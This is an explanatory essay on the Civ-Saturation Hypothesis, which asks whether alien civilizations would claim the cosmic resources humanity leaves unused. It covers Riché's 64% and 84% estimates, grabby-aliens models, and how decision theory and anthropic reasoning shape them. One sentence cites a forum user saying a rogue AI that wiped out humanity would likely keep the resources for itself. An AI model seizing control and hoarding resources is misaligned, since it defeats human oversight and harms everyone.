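# The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis: Would Other Civilizations Claim the Resources Humanity Leaves?

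## What does the hypothesis claim, and why would it matter?

The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that if humanity never reached distant stars and galaxies, other civilizations would eventually take most of the resources humanity's descendants would have taken. Riché (2025) set it out in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, a series of posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. His best guess is that others would claim 84% of humanity's share, and his conservative estimate is 64%. Both estimates depend on a contested view of how to count the effects of one's choices. Without that view, he calls the hypothesis mostly incorrect.

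### The argument it challenges

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the effects of present choices on the very far future, often rank preventing human extinction among their top priorities. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the classic case for doing so, starting with the number of potential lives lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilization could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸, so each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential human lives. For readers who doubt that simulated lives count, he gives a lower estimate of ten billion biological humans per star, which still implies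 a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives for each second of delay.

Bostrom concludes from this that a utilitarian who adds up welfare should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and anything people do now could bring settlement forward by years or decades at most, whereas failing to settle at all loses everything. By his arithmetic, cutting existential risk (the risk that something wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life, or permanently and drastically curtails its potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the EA Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, authors who use the phrase in discussions of extinction typically mean the loss from failed expansion, although Bostrom's own subtitle refers to the cost of delay.

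This argument holds only if the stars would otherwise go unused. A loss is the difference between two outcomes, and Bostrom's calculation compares a settled supercluster with an empty one. Suppose a family gives up its plot in a community garden and the next household on the waiting list takes it over. The family has lost a plot, but the town still gets about as many vegetables. The town's loss depends on whether there is a waiting list, how long the plot stands idle, and how well the new household gardens.

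Bostrom acknowledges the gap in a footnote, conceding that the larger the region, the less certain anyone can be that a civilization from elsewhere won't have colonized much of it before humans arrive, but he doesn't pursue the point. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a blog post about Bostrom's paper, raised the worry but played it down, suggesting that people who haven't thought carefully about the absence of visible aliens may overestimate the chance that most of the universe is already occupied. Perhaps they do, but Riché's claim requires only that other civilizations turn up eventually, not that any are out there already.

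### Three hypotheses

The page for Riché's series is dated January 21, 2025, and most of the posts appeared around March of that year. The 84% estimate comes from part 5, which is titled *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* in some versions and *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* in others. Riché did the research independently and was seeking funding to continue it. He called part 5 a first evaluation, so its figures are best treated as preliminary.

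A space-faring civilization, or SFC, is one that expands beyond its home system and takes control of resources over astronomical distances. The Civ-Saturation hypothesis is that even if humanity never creates an SFC, others will take most of the resources humanity's would have taken. The Civ-Similarity hypothesis is that humanity's SFC and the others would produce similar expected value per unit of resources. Together, these make up the Existence Neutrality hypothesis. If it is true, little value is lost if humanity creates no SFC, and improving the one it might create matters much more than making sure there is one.

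Civ-Saturation is only about who gets the resources. It could be entirely true of a universe in which every other civilization fills its galaxies with misery, or with nothing that matters to anyone. Some invented numbers show how much work the second hypothesis has to do. Say others would take 80% of what humanity leaves. If they use it as well as humans would have, the universe is 20% of humanity's contribution poorer. If they do half as well, it is 60% poorer, and if they produce nothing of value the whole contribution is gone, exactly as in Bostrom's picture. (If they produce things that are worse than nothing, the loss exceeds 100%.)

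Riché has defended Civ-Similarity mainly by arguing that nobody knows enough about how human or alien ancestry shapes the far future to say that one is better than the other. He also stresses that the claim is about the expected value of each kind of civilization, not how much control anyone has over it. Even if people today could steer humanity's future but not an alien one, the two could still have the same expected value.

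Riché's series page states Civ-Saturation as something to assume "when making decisions", which makes it a claim about what to bet on. His average weights each possible world by how much humanity's choice matters there, as well as by how probable that world is. The 84% is a share of resources averaged over worlds weighted in this way, not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

### The ideas behind the estimate

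The resources at issue lie in the reachable universe, the region that a civilization starting from Earth could ever get to. This region is limited because the expansion of space is speeding up. Some galaxies are already too far away for any ship leaving Earth to reach, however fast it travels.

Within that region, the quantity that matters most is SFC density, the number of potential SFCs per reachable universe. "Potential" includes those that would have arisen had others not got there first. If three people want to open a bakery on a street with room for only one, the density of potential bakers is three, even though only the quickest to sign the lease opens a shop. Had that person fallen ill, one of the others would have opened a bakery instead. If SFC density is far below one, whatever humanity leaves probably stays empty, whereas if it is far above one, other civilizations would claim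 most of it.

Two theories of rational choice are also relevant. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates a choice only by what it causes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates a choice by what one should expect given that one makes it, including what similar people then do. For example, a voter who stays home because of rain causes their party to lose one vote, which is the only loss that matters under CDT. But if ten thousand supporters of the same party face the same rain and reason in the same way, the voter's decision is also evidence that many of them are staying home, so under EDT their missing votes matter too.

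Two identical calculators given the same input show the same answer, although neither affects the other. Likewise, in a very large universe there may be people elsewhere who are in exactly the same state as people here, and so make the same choices. Riché's part 5 relies on a mild form of EDT in which a choice is linked only to the choices of these exact copies. By his account, exact copies exist if the universe is infinite, or if it is finite but large enough and its starting conditions come in discrete steps. If it is finite and some of those conditions vary continuously, exact copies should not exist. Copies matter to his estimate because, up to a point, universes with more civilizations also contain more copies.

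The self-indication assumption (SIA) has a similar effect, but it is a rule about belief, not choice. A hotel tosses a coin and admits one guest on heads or ninety-nine on tails. You are a guest, and like any other guest, you wake in an identical windowless room with no memory of arriving. Under SIA, you weight each possibility by the number of observers in your situation it contains, so you should think tails ninety-nine times as likely as heads. Someone who rejects SIA might stay at fifty-fifty because somebody would have woken up either way. Applied to the universe as a whole, SIA gives more weight to the possibility that civilizations at humanity's stage are common.

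### Why an empty sky doesn't settle it

The Fermi observation, that humans see no sign of alien civilizations, counts against this. Bostrom's *Where are they?* points out that no aliens have visited and that, when he wrote, nearly fifty years of listening with steadily better radio telescopes had turned up no signal. If space-faring civilizations are common enough to take over whatever humanity leaves, why haven't they taken it already?

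Part of the answer is that telescopes show the past. A civilization one billion light-years away might have begun expanding 500 million years ago at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the stretching of space, light from the start of that expansion would reach Earth 500 million years from now, and the civilization's ships would arrive about 110 million years later. Astronomers today would see no sign of the expansion. Because fast expanders arrive soon after their light by cosmic standards, one could already be on its way, unseen, from anywhere in a large region.

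Many of the relevant civilizations may also not exist yet. Based on an earlier simulation study, Riché roughly guesses that another civilization would reach a given resource anywhere from zero to 40 billion years or more after humanity could. For comparison, the universe is about 14 billion years old. A civilization that arrived 10 billion years after humanity could have would still get the galaxies, even though we see no trace of it in the sky today.

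The Fermi observation is evidence against the most crowded possibilities, in which some civilization should have reached Earth long ago, but it is much weaker evidence against moderate ones. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* estimates the number of civilizations using the full range of scientific uncertainty about the origins of life and intelligence, instead of a single best guess for each factor. On this approach, an empty sky is unsurprising, and it is also compatible with other civilizations existing. The average over all the possibilities can be a fairly full galaxy even if a nearly barren universe remains plausible.

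Whether humanity is alone matters a great deal. If it is, it has "a huge moral responsibility", in the words of the Oxford Martin School's *Why do philosophers care whether alien life is out there?*, because nobody else will fill the universe with life if humans fail to.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Others noticed the missing premise before Riché and drew different lessons from it. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz first assumed that a universe without humans stays empty, then dropped the assumption. Another species might evolve on Earth and go to space in the hundreds of millions of years the planet has left, or extraterrestrials might colonize this corner of the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz preferred humans to either, because the values people would hold after careful reflection probably depend on being human. How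 this changes the value of preventing extinction depends on how well the reader expects human settlement of space to go. A pessimist should expect the alternative to go worse, and so has more reason to keep humans around. An optimist should moderately lower the value of preventing extinction. For a reader torn evenly between the two outlooks, Brauner and Grosse-Holz's rough estimate was that preventing extinction becomes *more* valuable, the reverse of what Riché suggests.

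Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, challenged the usual argument that human extinction would be enormously bad. Most of the value the universe could ever hold, the argument goes, lies in futures where humanity lasts and flourishes, and extinction cuts those futures off. Now suppose astronomers find intelligent life on a nearby planet, and suppose alien lives matter morally. Civilizations must then be common, and one of them will fill the space humanity leaves, so the conclusion no longer follows. Tabarrok added that such a discovery isn't strictly necessary, because some theories already predict that expanding civilizations will fill the universe, based on humanity's early arrival and the lack of any sign of aliens.

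A year later, two philosophers closely associated with longtermism discussed the point. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord (2023) modelled the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve. William MacAskill objected in the comments that a curve for "humanity" leaves out whoever might come instead. He wrote that one could reasonably think there is a 90% chance of aliens settling the systems humans would have settled, and that they would do about as much good there. Preventing extinction would then change how those resources are used, but not whether they are used. Ord replied that he meant the curve to track what follows from humanity's choices, not all the value in the universe, though effects on alien civilizations should count. Read literally, that would include MacAskill's point, because leaving galaxies free for others is an effect on them. Ord also disagreed about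 the facts, saying he thought it more likely that humanity is alone in the part of the universe it can affect.

The same idea had also appeared in forum questions. In *Alien colonization of Earth's impact*, EA Forum user Evira pointed out that a pandemic that killed everyone would leave resources available to aliens, whereas a rogue AI would probably keep them for itself. A question on LessWrong described Existence Neutrality without naming it, asking what should change if aliens would come and would produce as much value per unit of resources as humanity would.

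These discussions lacked an estimate of how much of humanity's share others would take, averaged in a way suited to making decisions. MacAskill's 90% was an example of a view someone might hold, and Tabarrok's argument started from an imagined discovery. Riché's part 5 supplied a number and a method for reaching it. He took a spread of guesses about SFC density, estimated how much of humanity's share would go unclaimed without humanity at each density, and averaged the results, weighting each possible world by its probability times the stakes of humanity's choice there. He ran no new simulations and took his inputs from two existing models of how civilizations appear and spread.

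## How much of humanity's share would others claim?

If we knew the whole future of a single universe, we could list every galaxy that humanity's SFC would reach first. The share lost is the fraction of these galaxies that would go unused if humanity stayed home, because no other civilization would ever reach them. The share recovered is the remaining fraction.

### One universe at a time

In Riché's simplest model, the share lost falls as SFC density rises. All the civilizations appear at the same moment, in random and unrelated places, and spread at the speed of light. If the density is D, then on average D civilizations are close enough to reach any given galaxy. The number varies between galaxies, and the chance that it is zero is e⁻ᴰ (e is about 2.718), which Riché takes as the share lost. This share is 99% when there is one SFC per hundred reachable universes, 37% at one per reachable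 universe and 5% at three. Above three, adding or removing one civilization hardly changes how much of space is claimed.

The formula makes the drop look steeper than it is, because e⁻ᴰ is a fraction of everything humanity *could* reach, and others would beat humanity to some of that. At a density of one, humanity would get first to 63% of its reachable universe, including the 37% that no one else could reach. Without humanity, 37/63, or 58%, of what it would have taken would therefore go to waste. At a density of D, that fraction is D/(eᴰ − 1).

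| SFC density | Space that someone claims | Share lost, by Riché's formula | Share lost, out of what humanity would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.33 | 28% | 72% | 84% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 58% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 31% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 16% |

Riché's main estimates don't use this formula, so the correction doesn't change them. With the correction, though, the switch from an empty universe to a full one is more gradual than his table suggests.

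Real civilizations would also appear at different times, so Riché uses three measures of marginal civ-saturation (MCS). MCSh (h for humanity) is the share lost. MCSw (w for world) is the fraction of everything an extra civilization could reach, if added at a random place and time, that nobody else could. MCSc (c for correlated) is the fraction of the resources of a group of civilizations whose choices are correlated that nobody takes if none of them expands. If the group consists only of humanity's exact copies, MCSc equals MCSh.

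Riché bases decisions on MCSh because humanity isn't a random arrival. It knows roughly when it appeared and that nobody had taken Earth before then. If humanity had arrived very late in an almost full universe, it would get only the few resources that no one else could reach. Without humanity, 100% of that share would go unclaimed, though the loss would be negligible for the universe as a whole. An early arrival in the same universe would take an enormous territory, nearly all of which others would otherwise have claimed later.

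### What the density could be

Estimates for the Milky Way alone are little help in judging how much of humanity's share others would claim, because the reachable universe contains so many other galaxies. The figures in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019), the source of Riché's conservative estimate, imply about six billion. If one galaxy in a billion ever produced an SFC, humanity would almost certainly have no rival in the Milky Way, but about six other SFCs would arise within the reachable universe, enough to claim most of what humanity left. Proof that the rest of the Milky Way was lifeless would hardly help distinguish this scenario from one where humanity is alone in the reachable universe.

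Researchers study the larger region by modeling how civilizations appear and spread, then checking which versions of the model fit what humans observe. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) did this in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* for what they call grabby aliens, civilizations that expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they take, keep other civilizations from arising there, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. Their model has only three parameters.

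One is the number of hard steps, meaning evolutionary transitions that would take far longer on average than a planet stays habitable. If advanced life needs n of them, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time T grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. Hanson and colleagues use the timing of events in Earth's history to reach a middle estimate of six steps, and they consider three to twelve plausible.

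The other parameters are the speed of expansion and the rate at which grabby civilizations appear. Slow expanders would look large in the sky long before they arrived, so if grabby aliens exist and nobody sees them, they probably expand fast. Hanson and colleagues estimate the rate by treating humanity's date as a typical start date for a grabby civilization.

The model's main appeal is that it explains why humans are here so early. Small stars burn for much longer than the Sun, in some cases for trillions of years. If their planets can support life, the power law implies that more than 99% of advanced life would appear in the future. Grabby aliens would explain our early arrival, because any civilization that arrived much later would find the space taken. In the model, they already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, each civilization will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million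 galaxies, and humanity could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If humanity passed up its share of galaxies in such a universe, only a small part would be lost, because other civilizations would take almost all of them.

Tristan Cook rebuilt and extended this model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) and reached a different conclusion. Hanson and colleagues implicitly reason as if humans were a random draw from all the civilizations at about humanity's stage that ever exist. Reasoning the same way, Cook was about 85% confident that there are no grabby civilizations in the region humanity can still affect. A simpler explanation for humanity's date is that planets around long-lived stars can't support advanced life. In that case, humans are not especially early, and no deadline is needed to explain when they appeared.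 If one were certain that those planets are habitable, grabby aliens would become likely again. Cook also objects that Hanson and colleagues compare humanity with life on planets as short-lived as Earth when they estimate the hard steps, but with all advanced life when they measure how early humans are.

The date humanity appeared therefore doesn't establish on its own that the universe will fill up. Both estimates Riché relies on instead arrive at a crowded universe by giving more weight to possibilities that contain more copies of present-day humans.

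### Where 64% comes from

Finnveden estimates f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that ever produce an intergalactic civilization. Very little scientific evidence constrains f. His starting guess for the origin of life alone centres on one occurrence per 10¹⁰⁰ planets, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Two considerations then narrow f to a small range.

The absence of other civilizations in our galaxy is evidence that f is low. Finnveden assumes that civilizations take about as long to appear on a planet as humanity did, and that their probes travel at 80% of the speed of light. By his estimate, 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets could then have produced a civilization early enough and near enough to have reached the Milky Way by now. The chance that none of them did is (1 − f)ᴺ, where N is that number of planets. If f is much above 10⁻¹⁵, this chance is practically zero. If f is below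 10⁻²⁰, it is nearly 1, so an empty galaxy doesn't help us distinguish between values in that range.

Counting copies raises the estimate of f. If civilizations like ours arise ten times as often, there are about ten times as many exact copies of us, so Finnveden gives that possibility ten times the weight. The weights are the same whether he treats them as probabilities, under the self-indication assumption, or as measures of how much a choice matters, under a non-causal decision theory. The weight rises with f until the galaxy's emptiness becomes hard to explain. The median f is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. At that value, an average of about 0.7 civilizations should have been able to reach the Milky Way already, which leaves about a 50% chance of finding it empty.

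To turn f into territory, Finnveden ran a simulation of a sphere containing about 400 billion galaxies, represented by some 100,000 random points. It starts at the Big Bang and runs for about 60 billion years. Civilizations appear at random and expand, and each point records when the first one arrives. Finnveden compared those times with when probes leaving Earth now would get there. At the median f, Earth's probes come first to only 0.5% of the space they can reach, and others would eventually have arrived at almost all of that anyway. Averaged over every value of f, Earth gets about 5% of its reachable universe. Of this 5%, others would have claimed 64% and the remaining 36% would have stayed empty. (His summary rounds these to 70% and 30%.)

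The average loss is ten times the loss in the median case because, when civilizations are sparser, humanity would get far more resources and more would go to waste if it left them. The median case alone suggests that other civilizations would claim nearly everything humanity left.

Riché calls the 64% conservative, largely because Finnveden starts with a very pessimistic guess about the origin of life. That guess has almost no effect on the figure. When Finnveden centred the distribution on one origin of life per planet instead of one per 10¹⁰⁰, the median f moved from 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷. Timing probably matters more, as Riché recognizes in a footnote. In the model, humanity is a middling-to-late arrival because Earth formed rather late among habitable planets and other civilizations take about as long as humans did to develop.

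In Finnveden's model, only about 1.7% of the reachable universe (36% of 5%, calculated before rounding) would stay empty without humanity. Even so, others could recover almost any share of what humanity would take, depending on when humanity starts expanding. If humanity were by far the first to expand, it would take everything, and others could have recovered 98.3% of it. If it were by far the last, it would take only the 1.7% that nobody else could reach, and others would recover none of it.

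Finnveden also varied his assumptions. The expansion speed makes no difference if probes can keep reaccelerating, for an instructive reason. Tenfold faster travel means that civilizations from a thousand times the volume should have reached us, so the empty galaxy implies that they are a thousand times rarer per planet. Humanity's own reach grows by the same factor of a thousand, and the two changes cancel. Other assumptions matter more:

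- If probes start at 80% of the speed of light and can't reaccelerate, the share recovered is 51%.
- If civilizations typically develop faster than humanity did, it is 60%, and if they develop more slowly it is 73%.
- If habitable planets formed earlier than he assumed and civilizations develop quickly, it is 49%. If the planets formed later and civilizations develop slowly, it is 81%.

Counting copies gives the last of these possibilities about 7.5 times the weight of his main scenario before any astronomical evidence is considered, which is a reason to think 64% is low. When a commenter on the post questioned the precision of his estimates, Finnveden replied that he had little confidence in his exact distribution for f, but was much more willing to believe that others would occupy between 30% and 95% of the space in humanity's absence.

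### Where 84% and 90% come from

Cook's model is richer, with eight uncertain parameters. They cover the number and difficulty of the hard steps, delays, one-off hurdles that a planet either passes or fails, how long planets stay habitable, how hostile the early universe was, what fraction of civilizations become grabby and how fast they expand. The starting assumptions allow for civilizations being very rare. In the main version, there is about an even chance that civilizations at humanity's level arise less than once per observable universe, a region about twenty times the volume of the reachable one.

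Riché's e⁻ᴰ can be extended to describe how civilizations fill space over time. At any date, the fraction of space still unclaimed is e⁻ᴺ, where N is the expected number of civilizations that could have reached a typical point by then. N depends on when civilizations start and how fast they spread. These matter a lot because the expansion of space reduces how much late starters can reach. By Finnveden's figures, a civilization that starts ten billion years from now can reach only 15% of the volume humanity can.

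Cook then keeps the possibilities that fit when humanity appeared, the age of its planet and the lack of any visible grabby civilization. He weights each one for someone who wants to maximize total welfare and takes copies into account. The weight depends on the possibility's prior probability, the number of copies whose civilizations go on to expand, and the resources each of those civilizations gets. Such a person should act as if there will almost certainly be other SFCs, about 40 per reachable universe. In one high-scoring example world, an SFC from Earth grows larger than about 80% of the others, and it typically takes 20 billion years before anyone on Earth could see another. Humanity arrives early in that world, which may be why the share recovered is higher than in Finnveden's model.

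Cook's written results don't include an average share lost, so Riché estimated it from a graph in the report. The graph is a cumulative curve showing how much of the total weight belongs to worlds where the share lost is below any given level. The average is the area between the curve and the top of the graph. Riché first judged this area by eye at about 0.18, which would make the share recovered 82%. He then counted pixels, got 0.16, and reported 84%. The small gap between the two estimates suggests that the second digit is imprecise.

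The summary of Cook's report gives a figure of about 85%, which is close to the 84% but means nearly the opposite. Someone who reasons like Hanson and colleagues, or who cares about average instead of total welfare, would be about 85% confident that no grabby civilizations lie ahead.

Riché estimated the 90% by eye from another of Cook's graphs. That graph leaves out the last factor, resources, and weights worlds only by the number of copies. Crowded worlds count for more on this measure because they contain many copies, even though each ends up with little. Including resources shifts weight back to roomier worlds, where each copy has more to gain and other civilizations would claim a smaller share of it. Riché prefers the 84% because a longtermist cares about how much is at stake for each copy as well as how many copies there are.

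### What both models take for granted

The 64% and 84% estimates rest on shared assumptions, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Both models weight worlds by copies, use the empty sky to set the upper limit on density, and take some of their starting assumptions from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. If counting copies is a mistake, both estimates lose their support.

Both also assume that an SFC, once it sets out, expands in every direction until it meets another civilization or the expansion of space cuts it off, and that whoever arrives first keeps the territory. Finnveden also assumes that no civilization dies out after it starts spreading between galaxies. Riché adopts these assumptions, so his figures don't show what would happen if some civilizations stopped early. A civilization that settled only its own cluster would leave the rest of humanity's share untouched. But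 the empty sky is much weaker evidence against such civilizations, so there could be many more of them. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger. Finnveden lists the possibility that intergalactic travel is infeasible among his main uncertainties, but sets it aside on the grounds that humanity's choices would then have far less effect on the long-term future.

Expansion might also be harder to see than it is in these models. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that AI-run industry could spread through space without the conspicuous energy use that astronomers look for. If so, seeing no frontier is weaker evidence that nothing is expanding. Finnveden's 64% would hardly change, because it relies only on nobody having reached the Milky Way. The 84% uses the stronger observation that no grabby civilization is visible. Cook also calculated a version using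 only the fact that Earth isn't inside anyone's territory, but Riché chose the one based on visibility because it gives the more conservative answer. So if expansion is quiet, 84% is more likely to be too low than too high.

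## Why does the answer turn on decision theory, and what else could move it?

Riché's 64% and 84% are averages over possible worlds, some with almost no civilizations and some with many. Nobody knows which kind of world this is, so the result depends heavily on how much weight each kind gets.

### Averaging over possible worlds

Riché averages the share lost over possible worlds, giving each one a decision weight equal to its probability times the stakes of humanity's choice there. If p is the probability, s the stakes and L the share lost, then

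average share lost = Σ(p × s × L) ÷ Σ(p × s)

where Σ means "add up over all worlds". L comes from models of how civilizations spread, and p from astronomy, biology and a good deal of guesswork. Decision theory enters through s, which Riché considers setting in four ways:

- With no copies, the stakes are the resources that humanity's own descendants would get. They are highest where humanity is alone, and start to fall at a density of about one SFC per reachable universe, as neighbours take more of the space.
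- With exact copies, the stakes include what the descendants of all our exact copies would get. They rise with density up to about one, because more civilizations means more copies. Then they fall, because exact copies see an empty sky, and fewer civilizations do in a crowded universe.
- Approximate copies are people like us whose civilization could have appeared at any date. They needn't see an empty sky, so the stakes rise until civilizations have filled all the space and then level off.
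- The widest option counts everyone who shapes an SFC, meaning the smallest group whose traits would give 80% of the predictive power of knowing the whole civilization's. On Earth, Riché suggests, this might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the top ten thousand if power is more dispersed. The stakes follow much the same curve as for approximate copies.

The 64% and 84% figures are for exact copies. Riché has no figures for the two wider groups, but expects those figures to be higher. With no copies, he finds that others would recover at most 1% of humanity's share under Finnveden's distribution of densities and at most 50% under Cook's.

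These limits are rough because Riché treated the probability that the density is below three (99% for Finnveden and 50% for Cook) as the share lost. This counts a world with a density of two as a total loss, even though others would recover 69% of humanity's share there in the simple model where everyone starts at once. The error is probably small, because both distributions cover so many orders of magnitude that few worlds fall near that density. The limits also weight worlds only by probability. Weighting them by resources too would give emptier worlds more influence, so Riché expects the share recovered to be lower.

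Under causal decision theory (CDT), the answer depends heavily on the starting guess, as the gap between 1% and 50% shows. Finnveden's guess about the origin of life barely affects his result when copies count, but largely determines it when they don't. Riché concludes that the hypothesis is mostly incorrect under CDT. This fits Finnveden's distribution better than Cook's, under which others could claim a substantial minority of humanity's share.

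### An example with two worlds

Suppose there are two possible worlds, one empty and one crowded, and they are equally likely. In the empty world, humanity would take 1 unit of resources, all of which would go unused without it. In the crowded world, it would take 0.1 units, of which only 5% would go unused, but there are 100 times as many copies of us. (These numbers are invented.)

Without copies, the decision weights are 0.5 and 0.05. The average share lost is (0.5 × 100% + 0.05 × 5%) ÷ 0.55, or 91%, so others recover about 9%. With copies, the crowded world's weight rises from 0.05 to 5. Nothing in either world has changed, but the average share lost drops to 14% and others recover 86%.

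This doesn't make preventing extinction less valuable in absolute terms. If all civilizations use resources equally well, preventing extinction gains whatever would otherwise have gone unused, which is 0.50 units on average without copies and 0.75 with them. Doubling the good that humanity does with each unit improves everything humanity takes, including galaxies that another civilization would have claimed, so it is worth 0.55 without copies and 5.5 with them. Copies therefore multiply the value of preventing extinction by 1.5 and the value of improving the future by ten.

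The direction of the change doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Counting copies adds the gains in their regions to the gains here, so the total can't fall as long as those gains are positive. Riché nevertheless wrote in an EA Forum comment that, under EDT, extinction work has "a scale 84+% lower than when assuming CDT". That is wrong about absolute value, but it works better as a comparison with improving the future, which is how he puts it in part 5. In another comment, he agreed that the reduction is at most about tenfold; an 84% reduction is roughly sixfold.

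A causal decision theorist who accepts SIA can also reach 86%, but in this case the absolute value falls. They don't add up the gains of copies, but they think the crowded world is 100 times as likely as the empty one.

| View | Share recovered | Value of preventing extinction | Value of improving the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT without SIA | 9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| EDT without SIA | 86% | 0.75 | 5.5 |
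| CDT with SIA | 86% | 0.015 | 0.11 |

Someone who holds the last view is almost sure that humanity's survival makes little difference to how much of space gets used. So avoiding Riché's high figures requires rejecting both EDT and SIA. Rejecting SIA alone isn't enough because most non-causal decision theories have the same implications, as Finnveden noted in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*. Combining SIA with EDT would count the copies twice.

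### Do the copies count?

The EDT version requires exact copies to exist. Riché cites a 2011 estimate that the whole universe is more than 250 times larger than a Hubble sphere, roughly the region within which galaxies recede from us more slowly than light. A universe of that minimum size would be far too small for us to expect an exact duplicate of a person, so the argument requires one that is vastly larger or infinite. But an infinite universe contains infinitely many copies whether it is crowded or sparse, so "100 times as many" can only mean 100 times as many per unit of volume, and it is disputable whether value can be compared this way.

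If there are no exact copies, one could rely on approximate copies instead, but this requires a stronger commitment to EDT than the mild version used to reach the 84% figure.

Even if copies exist, it isn't obvious that their choices should affect ours. Oesterheld's paper on cooperation across the multiverse starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some decision theorists argue that you should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent, because cooperating makes it more likely that the opponent will too. Oesterheld applies this argument to civilizations elsewhere in a very large universe, and exact copies are the easiest case because no opponent could be more similar.

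Riché often describes this as controlling our copies, which is a stronger claim. DiGiovanni, in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, asks for a clear argument that people control the policy of agents who sufficiently resemble them, which he says many LessWrong users believe with great confidence. He shares the intuition that one should cooperate with an exact copy, but says this isn't enough to show control, because one can accept EDT without believing in such control. His objection doesn't affect Riché's estimate, which depends only on the evidential link.

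A causal decision theorist also objects to the evidential link. They can grant that exact copies of us exist and will choose as we do, but they hold that our choice has no effect on those copies. Suppressing a cough removes a sign of infection without curing anyone. In the same way, saving one civilization may be good news about others, but it saves only one. A defender of EDT can answer that someone can be infected without coughing, whereas an exact copy can't choose differently from us. The causal decision theorist accepts this but denies that it matters, because even a perfect correlation gives us no influence over the copies.

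Riché thinks CDT either conflicts with physics or can't be combined with a utility function that treats all copies and times alike, as impartiality seems to require. The second objection looks weak, because someone can care about distant galaxies as much as nearby ones and still think their actions can't affect the distant ones. Elsewhere, Riché treats the choice between the theories as an open question.

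He also argues that we may not need to choose between the theories. If someone unsure between them adds up their impact under both, EDT will dominate as long as there are many correlated agents. He calls this argument "not fully rigorous". In the two-world example, suppose the empty world contains only us and the crowded one contains 100 copies. Someone who gives EDT a 1% chance of being right would put the share recovered at 16%. If each world contained a million times as many copies, the same person would put it at 86%, because the impact under EDT, even weighted at 1%, would far exceed the impact under the other theory.

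This wager requires a common scale for the two theories, which a causal decision theorist needn't accept. It can also lead someone to act on a theory they think is 99% likely to be false. Riché uses similar reasoning to favour correlation with everyone who shapes an SFC, because they are astronomically more numerous than exact copies.

Some people reject much less extreme bets. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an EA Forum discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), MacAskill found it problematic to trade a flourishing civilization confined to the solar system for a 10% chance of one twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. If value doesn't grow in proportion to resources, weighting worlds by resources is a mistake under either decision theory.

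### Re-evolution and decay

Another intelligent species from Earth, as well as aliens, might replace humanity, since the planet should stay habitable for another one to two billion years. Riché's estimates leave out the chance that such a species evolves and goes to space. He thinks this omission could make them far too low, because life may tend to become more intelligent and better at evolving.

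The correction would matter most to people who don't count copies. In a comment quoted in Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, MacAskill says one could reasonably put the chance of another technologically capable species evolving if humans die out at 90%. If that species always went on to create an SFC, a 99% loss would shrink to about 10%, and Riché's 16% to under 2%. Delay would offset some of this reduction, because civilizations that start later can reach less. They would reach about a sixth less for each billion years of delay, if Finnveden's figure for a ten-billion-year delay reflects a steady decline.

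Mogensen, a philosopher who took part in the symposium, doubted that another technological species would evolve on Earth if humans died out. Citing Powell's *Contingency and Convergence*, he found it reasonably plausible that evolution doesn't tend to converge on technological culture that accumulates over generations. If so, other lineages are very unlikely to develop it. The disagreement is partly about which evolutionary step was hard. If it was getting from single cells to mammals, a pandemic that killed only humans wouldn't undo it, but if it was cumulative culture, another lineage would still have to develop it.

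The kind of catastrophe matters too. In the discussion Tremlett hosted, MacAskill described a point of no return at which humans and most other mammals die and technological intelligence never evolves again. He put the chance of reaching it this century at about 1–5%.

Resources may also decay before another civilization arrives. Riché guesses that this lowers his 84% to 79%. He gives a 50% chance that the main resource is dark energy, dark matter or free hydrogen and helium, which he expects to decay little or not at all. He gives another 20% to Earth producing a second SFC, which would make the wait short. For the remaining 30%, he assumes a loss of around 20%, based on an average wait of 20 billion years and the lifespan of K-type stars, which are somewhat smaller than the Sun and burn for about 100 billion years. Many larger stars will have burned out before humans could reach them. A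 30% chance of a 20% loss is an expected loss of 6%, and reducing 84% by 6% of its value gives about 79%.

If Riché weighted futures by how much energy they offer, the loss would almost disappear, because by his figures dark energy and dark matter make up 96% of the universe's energy and stars only 0.5%. But nobody knows how to use dark energy as a power source. Someone who expects civilizations to depend on stars, and doesn't expect Earth to produce a second SFC, should apply the whole 20% loss and get 67%.

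Riché's guess about decay also implies a 40% chance of re-evolution, since he gives a second SFC from Earth 20 of the 50 percentage points that remain after the first step. Applying that chance to the 16% share lost would raise the share recovered from 84% to about 90%, and his 6% for decay would lower it to 85%, so the two corrections roughly cancel.

### Does ignorance help the hypothesis?

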